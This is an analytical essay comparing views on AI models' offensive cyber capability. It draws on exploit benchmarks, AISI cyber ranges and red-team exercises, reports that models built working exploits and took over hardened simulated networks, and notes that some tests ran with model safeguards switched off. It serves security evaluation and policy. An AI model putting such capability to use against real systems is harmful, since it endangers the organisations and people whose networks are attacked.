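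Wiblin came to doubt this for three reasons. Apple has hardened the iPhone so thoroughly that only the best state-level attackers have ever shown they can break into one remotely, and doing so has become harder over time. Anthropic had not published enough to confirm that the model could break into fully updated Windows, Mac and Linux machines. And a model might find serious vulnerabilities in all of these systems but be unable to chain enough of them together to break in.

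Later evidence has weakened the last of these doubts the most. Wiblin was writing about Mythos Preview, and by September OpenAI was reporting that a different model had produced complete exploit chains against a hardened browser. His point about the iPhone has held up better, since neither OpenAI nor Irregular has reported a remote break-in to one.

Wiblin still thought that AI had become hugely important for cybersecurity and that many organisations had to respond. He pointed out that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 25 security bugs in January 2026 and 423 in April, and that for ordinary people it hardly matters how much of the increase was due to Mythos Preview and how much to other models and better harnesses. If GPT-5.5 was just as good, that was more worrying, because it meant the ability was spreading faster. He was 50/50 on whether people had overstated Mythos Preview's abilities.

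He also explained that he had never meant "almost any" to include networks cut off from the internet, or the best-protected military, intelligence and infrastructure networks. Viewers of a short video could not have known that. With those exceptions, the original claim was much closer to the view of careful believers in general hacking power.

### Does anyone think flaws don't matter?

The careful version of the general hacking power view is that nearly every system has a flaw that a good enough model can find and reach. Some people also hold a magical version, in which a powerful model gets into a system whether or not it has a flaw.

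Taken literally, the magical version makes no sense, because any way in counts as a flaw, and none of the informed people discussed here holds it. The Hacker-AI post, Anthropic's draft and OpenAI's definition are all based on vulnerabilities, and Wiblin's reasoning started from zero-days. The best evidence that anybody believes it is specialists' complaints about what other people hear. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, mentions rhetoric that AI is magic and can hack anything, but doesn't attribute it to anyone. A reader who works in intrusion detection commented under Wiblin's piece that everyone outside security keeps hearing that such models will soon exploit any system in the world. The reader thinks the models don't need to, because attackers who automate only part of an attack already leave defenders too little time to react.

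Refuting the magical version therefore does little to support the narrow view. Caruana's complaint about headlines that say AI "hacked the system" is a fair criticism of the headlines, but it doesn't address OpenAI's evidence. The magical version can still do harm, because a firm that accepts it has no reason to switch off a forgotten server. Under the careful version, the firm should switch the server off and also prepare for an intruder who gets in some other way.

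### Old flaws at a new scale

In 2016, two criminals hired a programmer to find out which leaked credentials still opened companies' private code on GitHub, a site where programmers store software. Sanabria recounts that more than 100,000 did. The criminals ranked the organisations by the popularity of their websites, and the taxi company Uber came first. They broke into Uber and had time to use only one other set of credentials before their arrest, leaving over 99.99% of the working credentials unused.

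Sanabria concludes that there were far more easy targets than attackers to exploit them. The other organisations on the list escaped because two people can do only so much in a day, not because their security was good. The figure probably exaggerates the point a little, since the arrest finally stopped the pair, and many of the credentials may have opened nothing worth stealing. But the furniture firm was in much the same position. Its test server ran for two years with a known vulnerability and nothing happened, which the owner could easily have mistaken for good security.

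A firm's yearly risk is roughly the chance that somebody makes a serious attempt, multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. Suppose one small firm in 200 faces a skilled intruder each year, and half of those attempts succeed. The risk is 0.25%. Now suppose clumsy AI agents try every firm once a year and succeed 10% of the time. The risk is then 10%, forty times as high, even though each attempt is a fifth as likely to work.

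The 10% has some basis. Sanabria describes research by the consulting firm NorForge into criminals who had used an AI agent to attack websites. The criminals were so unskilled that they had left their control panels open to the internet, where the researchers could read their instructions, some only two words long. About 90% of the attacks failed. Sanabria rightly cites this against the talk of magic, but the costs also make it good evidence for the scale view. Each attempt cost $4.17 on average, and each success cost about $50. At that price, a criminal can afford many failures, and a thirty-person furniture firm is worth attacking.

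Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, explains why the number of attackers should grow. He recalls the hacker group L0pht, seven of whose members testified to US senators in 1998 that half an hour would be enough for them to bring the internet down. There was some boasting in this, but doing such damage then took real skill. Later, "script kiddies" had the ability without the skill, because they ran tools that other people had written and understood little of what they were doing. Schneier thinks that AI is now widening this gap dramatically, since a model can break into a network with very little direction.

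Schneier adds that skill used to come with restraint. Any doctor knows how to poison somebody, but the long training also teaches an ethical code, so murderous doctors are rare. People who get the ability from a machine may belong to no profession and follow no rules. This argument fits medicine better than computer crime, where many skilled people have had no scruples. Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tested the hacking abilities of its most advanced models, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the most advanced ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, closely resemble state hackers in talent and tools. The argument about numbers does not depend on the one about ethics.

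Schneier also asserts that small models which anyone can download, especially when used in groups, are already as good as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. That is hard to reconcile with the lag that IAPS estimated for Chinese models. But the scale view doesn't depend on this claim either, because models that are some months behind may be good enough to break into a forgotten server.

Saxe shares the narrow view of attackers' methods. He told ChinaTalk that attackers were mostly deceiving people and exploiting known vulnerabilities rather than relying on models to find zero-days. The change he sees is that one person can now manage many agents at once. He suspects this helps weaker states, and groups with no hackers of their own, more than it helps the best state programmes, which may never have been short of labour. He also thinks the victims are often organisations such as regional hospital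 networks, where one or two people from the IT department may handle security.

As a rough guide, Saxe suggests that AI might make criminals about three times as productive, as he thinks coding agents have done for software engineers. He is far from certain, and would have policymakers plan for no change, a somewhat worse situation and a dramatic increase in attacks as equally likely outcomes. When he spoke, little extra damage could be traced to AI, and he thought criminal gangs might adopt new technology no faster than other businesses do. The rise in attacks that the NCSC saw in the autumn makes "no change" harder to believe.

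An anonymous reader raised a good objection in the comments under Schneier's essay, arguing that the number of script kiddies doesn't matter because defences that stop one of them will stop them all. This is true of some defences, such as switching off the furniture firm's test server, but not of those that only work most of the time. If a deceptive message has a one in a thousand chance of fooling the bookkeeper, a thousand independent messages have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. On the scale view, then, the precautions that gain most in value are those that work however often attackers try to get past them.

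In the summer of 2026, the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about AI models that can break into networks without help. Schneier notes that specialists had been giving the same advice for years, and that the agencies themselves called it more urgent, not new. Ahmad and Horne could agree with that, and Caruana already accepts that cheap attacks put small victims within reach. The scale view amends the narrow one. It keeps the same list of flaws but changes who may attack, since many small organisations used to have, in practice, no attackers.

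The three views lead to different predictions, given here for general hacking power in its careful version.

| View | Hardened systems | Small organisations | Basic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow view | Models usually fail, because few flaws remain within reach | Models get in where a familiar flaw is open, and seldom once the owner has closed it | Very valuable, because they remove the flaws that models use |
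| General hacking power | Models often get in, given enough time and computing power | Models get in almost whenever someone aims one at them | Worth having, but they mostly delay a capable intruder |
| Scale view | Little changes, because attackers have easier targets | Attacks rise sharply, above all on firms that nobody used to bother with | More valuable than before, because many more attackers will test them |

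## Finding and exploiting flaws in software: what the tests show

The choice among the three views depends largely on how often a model can find a flaw and use it to break in. Researchers have tested both skills on real software, but most tests give the model a vulnerability and ask for a working exploit, so they measure only exploitation.

The distinction between finding and exploiting flaws already mattered in 2024, when Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested GPT-4 on fifteen known vulnerabilities. It exploited 87% of them when given their published descriptions, but only 7% without them. Finding the flaw was the harder part then, but with this year's models and much harder targets, exploiting it has become harder.

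### Exploiting flaws in Firefox

Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, found a number of vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox 147 that runs the code in web pages. Mozilla fixed them all in Firefox 148. Anthropic also tested whether the model could exploit them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway in 29 more attempts.

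Both models worked from the same vulnerabilities, so the difference between them was entirely in how well they exploited them. Opus 4.6 could find these flaws but hardly exploit them.

The test left out some of Firefox's protections, most importantly the process sandbox, which keeps a web page's code from reaching the rest of the computer. An exploit that worked in the test would therefore have taken over something like a single browser tab. Against a real Firefox user, an attacker would normally have needed at least one more vulnerability to escape the sandbox. The model also made many attempts on the same set of vulnerabilities, so the figure of 181 is not a count of different vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues describe a complete chain in another test, from a web page into the operating system, but Anthropic's researchers worked with the model on the later stages.

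The spring figures are out of date. The test now has 50 groups of crashes, with five attempts at each. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports 245 full exploits in 250 attempts. The test still omits the sandbox, and a score of 98% leaves almost no room to measure a better model. Mythos 5.2 has since replaced 5.1.

This happens to most such tests. In Constantin (2026), *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, says his company's agents beat every public test of hacking skill within four weeks.

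### A thousand open-source projects

Another of Anthropic's tests requires both skills. The company runs its models on roughly a thousand open-source projects from a Google programme that checks such software for bugs. The model gets a fully updated program and a place to start, but no hint about where a vulnerability might be. Anthropic grades the worst damage the model can do on a five-step scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over what the program does next (tier 5).

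In an April test that gave each model one attempt at each of about 7,000 starting points, Opus 4.6 and its smaller relative Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest tiers and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest tiers, a little more than twice as many, and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It also took complete control of ten programs, while the other two models took control of none, so its lead was larger in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

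The September version uses about 830 starting points from 228 projects, so its numbers can't be compared with April's. They can be compared with each other, and with the Firefox results for the same models:

| Model | Found a vulnerability (open-source test) | Took complete control (open-source test) | Full exploits in Firefox, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 221 |
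| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 245 |

The three models found vulnerabilities equally often, but differed considerably in how well they could exploit them. In July, Anthropic had similarly described Opus 5 as better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. It also said it had not trained Opus 5 specifically for security work. So the restricted models differ from the others more in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

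For the first column, Anthropic chose starting points where someone already knew of an input that crashed the program, so a score near 80% may be close to the highest any model can get. A harder test might still separate the models. According to Kovacs, the ability to find flaws improved again with Mythos 5.2.

Even the best of the three models rarely completes the last step, succeeding from 17 of about 830 starting points (2%). Someone who holds the narrow view can point out that the model finds flaws in most of these programs but takes over very few. But a crash is sometimes all an attacker wants, and an attacker can do serious harm without taking over every program.

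### The same model against two operating systems

Carlini and colleagues also had Mythos Preview look for zero-days in important software. They told it little more than to find a vulnerability. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old vulnerability cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Results for two other operating systems show how much depends on the defences around a flaw. In FreeBSD, the model found a 17-year-old vulnerability and, with no human help after the first request, built an exploit that let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server running a certain file-sharing service. The exploit worked because the protections that normally stop such attacks happened not to cover that piece of code.

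Mythos Preview found a number of vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, many of which an attacker could have triggered from another machine. But after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of those remotely, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layers of defence. The model succeeded only when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine.

This is some of the best evidence for the narrow view, because the Linux flaws were real, the model had found them, and the protections still held. But it covers only one model, in April. OpenAI has since reported much larger numbers for its restricted GPT-6 Cyber. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), that model reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and built 948 working exploits. These exploits, too, raise the privileges of an intruder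 who already has some access to a machine. They would not have got anyone into the furniture firm's network, but they could have turned limited access to its test server into full control.

Carlini and colleagues expect the models to weaken some protections more than others. Some defences only make an attack tedious, which does little to stop a model. Others put up a hard barrier, for instance by hiding where things are in the computer's memory, and the researchers think these remain worth having. A model can get past such a barrier, but it usually has to find another vulnerability first.

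### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the largest public test of exploitation, came out in May 2026. It used 898 vulnerabilities that had affected real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, the model got the source code, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggered it. The model then had two hours to gain control of the program and read a secret it could not have reached otherwise.

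Reading the secret alone did not count as full success. A second AI system reviewed the record of the attempt to judge whether the model had used the vulnerability it was given or got in another way. The researchers ran the main test with the standard protections off, then repeated the successful tasks with them on.

| Model | Read the secret | Did so through the intended flaw | Still succeeded with protections on |
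|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks, or 17%. That somewhat understates its skill, because the researchers told Epoch AI that they estimate only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities allow an attacker to take control at all. The model therefore solved roughly a quarter of the solvable tasks. The time limit also mattered, because Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks when the researchers allowed six hours, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first thirty minutes.

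The standard protections stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits, 83% of GPT-5.5's, and all of those by the four weakest models. Ordinary hardening therefore helps a lot, but a fair number of exploits by last spring's best models already got past it.

Lack of skill doesn't explain all of the low scores. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged a vulnerability unusable, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. OpenAI had switched off its filters for the test. With them on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any attempt.

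In its September system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 beat Mythos 5 on a slightly smaller version of ExploitGym. Each model judged its own attempts, which is a weaker check than the one Wang and colleagues describe. They compared two AI judges with human experts on 58 attempts. One judge agreed with the experts every time. The other, Opus 4.6, made two mistakes, both times concluding that the model had used the intended vulnerability when it had used something else.

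ExploitBench, the test built on 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome, is a better sign of progress because it leaves the main protections on. In May, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had reached full control on 21 of the 41. By September, Mythos 5.1 had reached it in 222 of 410 runs, and GPT-6 Astra had the perfect score that OpenAI warned might be inflated.

### Getting in through a different flaw

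Mythos Preview read the secret 69 times without using the vulnerability it had been given, and GPT-5.5 did so 90 times. Wang and colleagues reviewed some of these attempts and found two patterns. In the more common one, the model came across a more useful vulnerability nearby while studying the intended one, and switched. Occasionally, the model concluded that the intended vulnerability was unusable and looked for another in the program.

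So a test designed to measure exploiting also showed models finding flaws. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because the programs were old versions with several known vulnerabilities, some of which the models may have remembered from training. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues noticed in their own work that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published accounts of how to exploit a Linux vulnerability. But an attacker can use a flaw whether the model discovered it or remembered it.

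The gap between the two leading models also depends on the measure. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at exploiting a given vulnerability, by 157 to 120, but barely ahead in how often it got in at all, by 226 to 210. The second measure should matter more to owners of computer systems.

These detours complicate the narrow view's advice to remove flaws. A defender who read about one dangerous vulnerability in an old program and blocked only that one would often have gained nothing. Updating the whole program is safer because it also removes other flaws that already have fixes. For the same reason, the furniture firm has reason to switch off its forgotten test server rather than just repair the one vulnerability that a scanner reports.

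### Does it take the strongest models?

AISLE based its claim about small models on a test of whether eight cheaper models could identify two of the vulnerabilities showcased as Mythos Preview's finds. All eight identified the FreeBSD vulnerability. Only one fully identified the OpenBSD vulnerability, and another partly identified it.

AISLE gave the models a great deal of help. It showed them the relevant piece of code instead of the whole system and explained what the code did. For OpenBSD, it even pointed them to the comparison of numbers that contained the mistake. AISLE didn't ask the models to build exploits, and it accepted that doing so might need a model like Mythos Preview. It also sells a product that finds vulnerabilities with AI, so it had a commercial interest in concluding that the surrounding software matters more than the model.

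Semgrep, another security company, tried something closer to Anthropic's original search. It gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the right file and asked them to find vulnerabilities in it. None found either one, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the exact function. These failures are good evidence against the conclusion some people drew from AISLE's result, that any cheap model could have done the same work. They aren't conclusive, because Anthropic's search of OpenBSD used a thousand runs, and a model that fails in a few trials might succeed in a thousand.

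AISLE later found the FreeBSD vulnerability again with cheaper models, this time using software that narrowed their search. It did not claim to have done the same with the OpenBSD vulnerability, which was subtler.

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog I've done some things, sets out a fairer way to test this. It takes nine vulnerabilities that Mythos had found and asks other models to search the unrepaired code without help. Several models could identify all nine when told where to look and what to look for. This is less surprising than it seems, because the test includes only vulnerabilities that a leading model could recognise. Still, it fits AISLE's result. The hard part is knowing where to look in millions of lines of code.

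An attacker can often skip that difficulty by starting from a published patch, which *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls a roadmap to the bug. In the same research, also covered in Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos Preview turned newly published vulnerabilities in Firefox and Windows into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. Anthropic chose vulnerabilities published after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have remembered them.

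By the autumn, building working exploits no longer required a restricted model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Mozilla publishes some fixes before it sends them to users, and the model used these to build attacks on six recent releases of Firefox. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a person's files and saved passwords. The computing cost was about $1,000.

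In May, an earlier model in the same series had solved four of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and none when protections were on. The two tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but defenders should probably no longer rely on access restrictions to keep this skill from criminals. The strongest models are still the best at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-checked code, but a cheaper model may be enough to exploit a flaw whose fix is already public.

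### False alarms and unfamiliar software

Bruce Schneier also cautioned that outsiders didn't know how many false alarms the model had produced alongside its published successes, and that it might do worse on software unlike anything in its training data.

False alarms matter because somebody has to check each report. In an early set of results, all 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic reported to Mozilla were real. But Anthropic had concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. A logic error, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, may not cause a crash, so no tool can check it as reliably. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview also found many logic errors, but acknowledge that they don't have a near-perfect check for these.

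Contractors also reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. That figure measures how well the model judged severity, but not how many of its thousands of unreviewed reports were false.

Results from outside Anthropic vary a lot. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview produced one minor vulnerability and four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data. When hardly any real flaws are left, even a careful searcher's reports will be mostly wrong, so a high share of false alarms doesn't necessarily mean the model searched carelessly. The curl maintainers thought there were few false alarms.

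The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, had the opposite experience. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports from Anthropic's free scanning service in the autumn. Each came with a way to reproduce the problem, and pancake could test every one and spotted no false alarms. The maintainer had already fixed everything OpenAI's programme found earlier in the year. pancake gives much of the credit to Anthropic's harness, which runs the program and verifies each finding before reporting it. This suggests that the false-alarm rate depends heavily on whether the harness can check the model's guesses, so there may be no single figure to publish.

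There is less evidence on Schneier's other doubt. Nearly all the tests use famous open-source programs, whose code the models have almost certainly seen in training. Wang and colleagues list Windows, iOS and Android among the targets that ExploitGym leaves out. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems after reconstructing readable code from the finished programs. When Anthropic made this claim in April, the software's makers had not yet fixed any of those vulnerabilities, so outsiders could not examine them. None of these tests covers software that a contractor writes for one customer, such as the furniture firm's ordering page. A model may know such code less well, but usually nobody has checked it for mistakes.

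The tests also leave out misconfigurations and exposed credentials, so a model's score on Firefox doesn't measure how well it would notice them. Tests on simulated networks come closer to measuring this.

### Where people are still needed

Ning Zhang's point that people still had to connect the dots fairly described much of this work in the spring. In May, Wang and colleagues wrote that the models were not yet reliable across all targets, and that skilled attackers could complete a model's unfinished exploit themselves. Anthropic's researchers had done much the same with their browser exploits.

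There were already exceptions. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. They had the company's own model and perhaps colleagues to ask, so a criminal with no training might not have done as well. But the FreeBSD exploit didn't need an expert either, and in the autumn GLM 5.3 carried out its attack on Firefox without human help.

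Defenders also need skilled people to check reports and decide which ones matter. The maintainer of radare2, known as pancake, looks after more than a million lines of code as a hobby. Under the project's rules, the maintainer should fix and disclose any known vulnerability within 24 hours, but pancake received reports of 372 vulnerabilities in one email.

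## Breaking into whole networks: what the simulations show

The furniture firm's intruder had to do several things that tests on single programs don't measure, such as noticing a stored password and guessing that it might work on another machine. Researchers test these skills on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defences.

Most ranges contain deliberate weaknesses. A model that gets through one shows that it can exploit a poorly secured network, which hardly anyone in this debate doubts. The three views differ on networks that competent people have tried to secure, and there was little public evidence about those until December 2026.

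### A weak network with a planted route

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small company with weak defences. AISI planted a 32-step route through it for models to find, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete the route.

Earlier models had been getting steadily further in exercises like this. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite NCSC figures from March, when the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, up from almost no progress eighteen months before. A full attempt cost about £65. The models did badly at reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does without its source code) and at managing several processes at once.

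Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, each of which tests a single skill. It therefore had most of the individual skills but often failed to complete a long sequence of steps.

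A month later AISI tested a newer version, the one Anthropic's partners received. The Decoder reported that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that it also solved AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which involves the systems that control industrial equipment, in three of ten. The April version had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems.

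AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The test range, The Last Ones, had no defenders and few protective tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results fit the narrower threat model, because the flaws were already there and the model found them. But AISI could not have learned from this range how a model performs when nobody has left a route through the network.

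### A model that anyone can download

By July, a few companies' restricted models were no longer the only ones with this ability. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on the 32-step network it reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. It performed about as well as Opus 4.6 had in April. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest of them finished six or seven times in ten.

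Ten attempts is a small sample, and one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The comparison also slightly overstates what the American models can do for most customers, who can't switch off the safeguards as the testers did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

The two institutes also ran Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a test built on vulnerabilities in Chrome. It didn't reach full control on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. Yet the same model occasionally took over a whole simulated company network. That makes sense if breaking into a weak network, unlike a well-made browser component, mostly requires noticing and combining ordinary mistakes. The result is good evidence for the scale view as well as the narrow one, because anyone can run such a model as often as they can afford to.

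### When most of the machines are sound

Most machines on a real network are of no use to an intruder, who has to find the few that are useful. Three groups of researchers have included this difficulty in their simulations by mixing vulnerable machines or services with secure ones, and two of the groups also added defences.

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang et al., October 2025) tested seven models on tasks of increasing realism. Several models could exploit one particular vulnerability when it was presented on its own, but none could exploit it when it was part of a larger network. In tasks that required moving from one machine to the next, the models often took over the outermost server but got no further. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.241 out of 1 overall.

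The hardest PACEbench tasks put a vulnerable website behind a web application firewall, a filter that blocks requests that look like attacks. The three firewalls used were up to date and had no publicly known vulnerabilities, so a model had to find a new way past them. All seven models scored zero, with five attempts at each task. Liu, Huang and colleagues concluded that current models "do not yet pose a generalized cyber offense threat". That conclusion was reasonable in 2025, although several of the models were small, cheap versions even then. The scores are now mainly useful as a baseline for measuring change since then.

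Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) describes a larger experiment from June 2026, in which researchers tested 19 models against 300 servers. Each server ran a vulnerable service alongside one or three secure ones, and the researchers did not tell the models which service was vulnerable. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, and generally more capable models tended to do better.

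The 69.3% figure measures how often the best model found and used an opening that was certain to exist, because every server in the experiment had a vulnerable service. It is not the chance of breaking into any given server. If one real server in twenty had such an opening, the same skill would succeed against about 3.5% of them, so an attacker who tried ten thousand would get into about 350. Supporters of the narrow view would focus on the 95% of servers that were never at risk, while supporters of the scale view would focus on the 350 break-ins.

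Of the three experiments, *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative about how models behave inside a network. The researchers, most of them at Fudan University, built eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, 113 of which were decoys that led nowhere. Some networks had antivirus software, some had honeypots (fake systems set up only to reveal intruders), and some had an AI-simulated defender that reacted to suspicious activity. Each model received only the address of an entry point and had two hours.

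GPT-5.5 did best, completing 31.7% of the tasks on average, and 46.3% when the researchers told it about the specific weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 15.0%, not counting twelve attempts in which it refused to continue. Among the Chinese models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 12.2%, GLM 5.1 11.4% and Kimi 2.6 5.7%. These models are now out of date, but the reasons they failed are still interesting.

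The models wasted many steps on machines that had no weakness, where an experienced tester would have moved on. In one network they broke into the company's internal wiki but failed to search it properly for the password that would have opened the next stage. The equivalent at the furniture firm would be taking over the test server and never finding the administrator's password. An AI system built specifically for security testing failed at the same point. Ning Zhang and Justin Elze had described this same weakness, that models are better at getting in than at deciding what to do next.

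The models also kept setting off honeypots and left warnings in the logs that a defender could have followed. But when the antivirus software deleted a program that a model had planted, the model could alter the program and quickly regain its position.

In separate tests on websites, GPT-5.5 found real vulnerabilities that the researchers had not included, among them a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI. So even a test built around known flaws may contain others that its builders don't know about.

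### Zero Energy: a hardened network with no planted route

AISI then built a range called Zero Energy to test the disputed case directly. This is the network without a planted flaw that both of OpenAI's Astra models solved. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several defences that the furniture firm lacked. The corporate, management and research parts of the network each had their own system for managing accounts. Administrators worked from a dedicated machine, the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and protective software ran on its computers.

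The models started on a machine with a connection to the network but no credentials for it. AISI told them only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. An unrelated technical fault cut its twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote in a post that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

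The five hours in that headline come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared this with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that building a network is a different task from breaking into it. A fair comparison would need human experts to attack the same network.

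AISI was most struck that both Astra models got in by doing what it called "original and experimental security research". They made guesses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test those guesses, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. It also said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for the two models.

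GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is surprising because it had done nearly as well as its successor on simpler exercises. In Irregular's short network-attack tasks, it averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. One possible explanation is that small differences add up over a long attack. A model that gets each step right 94% of the time and can't recover from a mistake would finish a 32-step chain only about 14% of the time. Another is that Zero Energy required research that Irregular's tasks didn't. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions.

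The tests differ too much to compare their scores directly, but it helps to see what each test's builders left for the models to find.

| Test | Weaknesses left on purpose | Defences | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACEbench, defended tasks (October 2025) | One website vulnerability behind each filter | Up-to-date filters | None solved |
| The Last Ones (April to July 2026) | A complete route | Very few | 6 or 7 of 10 attempts |
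| 300 servers (June 2026) | One vulnerable service on each server | Secure services as distractions | 69.3% |
| AgentCyberRange, company networks (June 2026) | Several in each network | Decoys, and in some networks antivirus software or a simulated defender | 31.7% of tasks |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | None | Many standard protections, but nobody responding | 12 of 12 runs |

### What was missing from Zero Energy

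AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their safeguards off, so the results do not show what the public can do with them. The $168 is therefore the computing cost for someone who already has a model without safeguards. A criminal would first have to get one, or wait for a downloadable model of similar ability.

The network also had no person or AI system watching for intruders and responding to them, only automated software protecting the machines. A response might well have made a difference. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, long enough for an alert team to act, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only about half of Irregular's tasks on avoiding detection.

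Real security teams do not always notice an intruder. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on exercises in which specialists from the US agency CISA attacked two organisations that run critical infrastructure and gained control of the central account system in both. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion. Skilled people could therefore already do something close to what the Astra models did in a simulation, but against real organisations with security staff.

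The network was also small and unusual. It had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, no real users, and none of the old, neglected equipment that builds up in a real company. This gave the models less to search through, but also fewer mistakes to find and nobody to deceive.

The network was also easier to attack than its design suggests. AISI had turned off some of the protections built into Windows because they did not work well in the simulation. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, the software lacked any updates issued since the end of August. Many real companies are further behind on updates than that, but a well-run one might not be.

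The most important limitation is a misconfiguration that let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines at the edge of the network. The models still had no credentials, but AISI says the error effectively gave them an unintended foothold. According to Thesis9, AISI plans to run its next version both from outside the network and from a position within it, so that it can distinguish skill at breaking in from skill at attacking from inside.

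Every run also used the same network, with the same mistake in it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which shows that it is very reliable against Zero Energy. But because AISI's sample includes only one hardened network, we can't infer how many others the model could get into.

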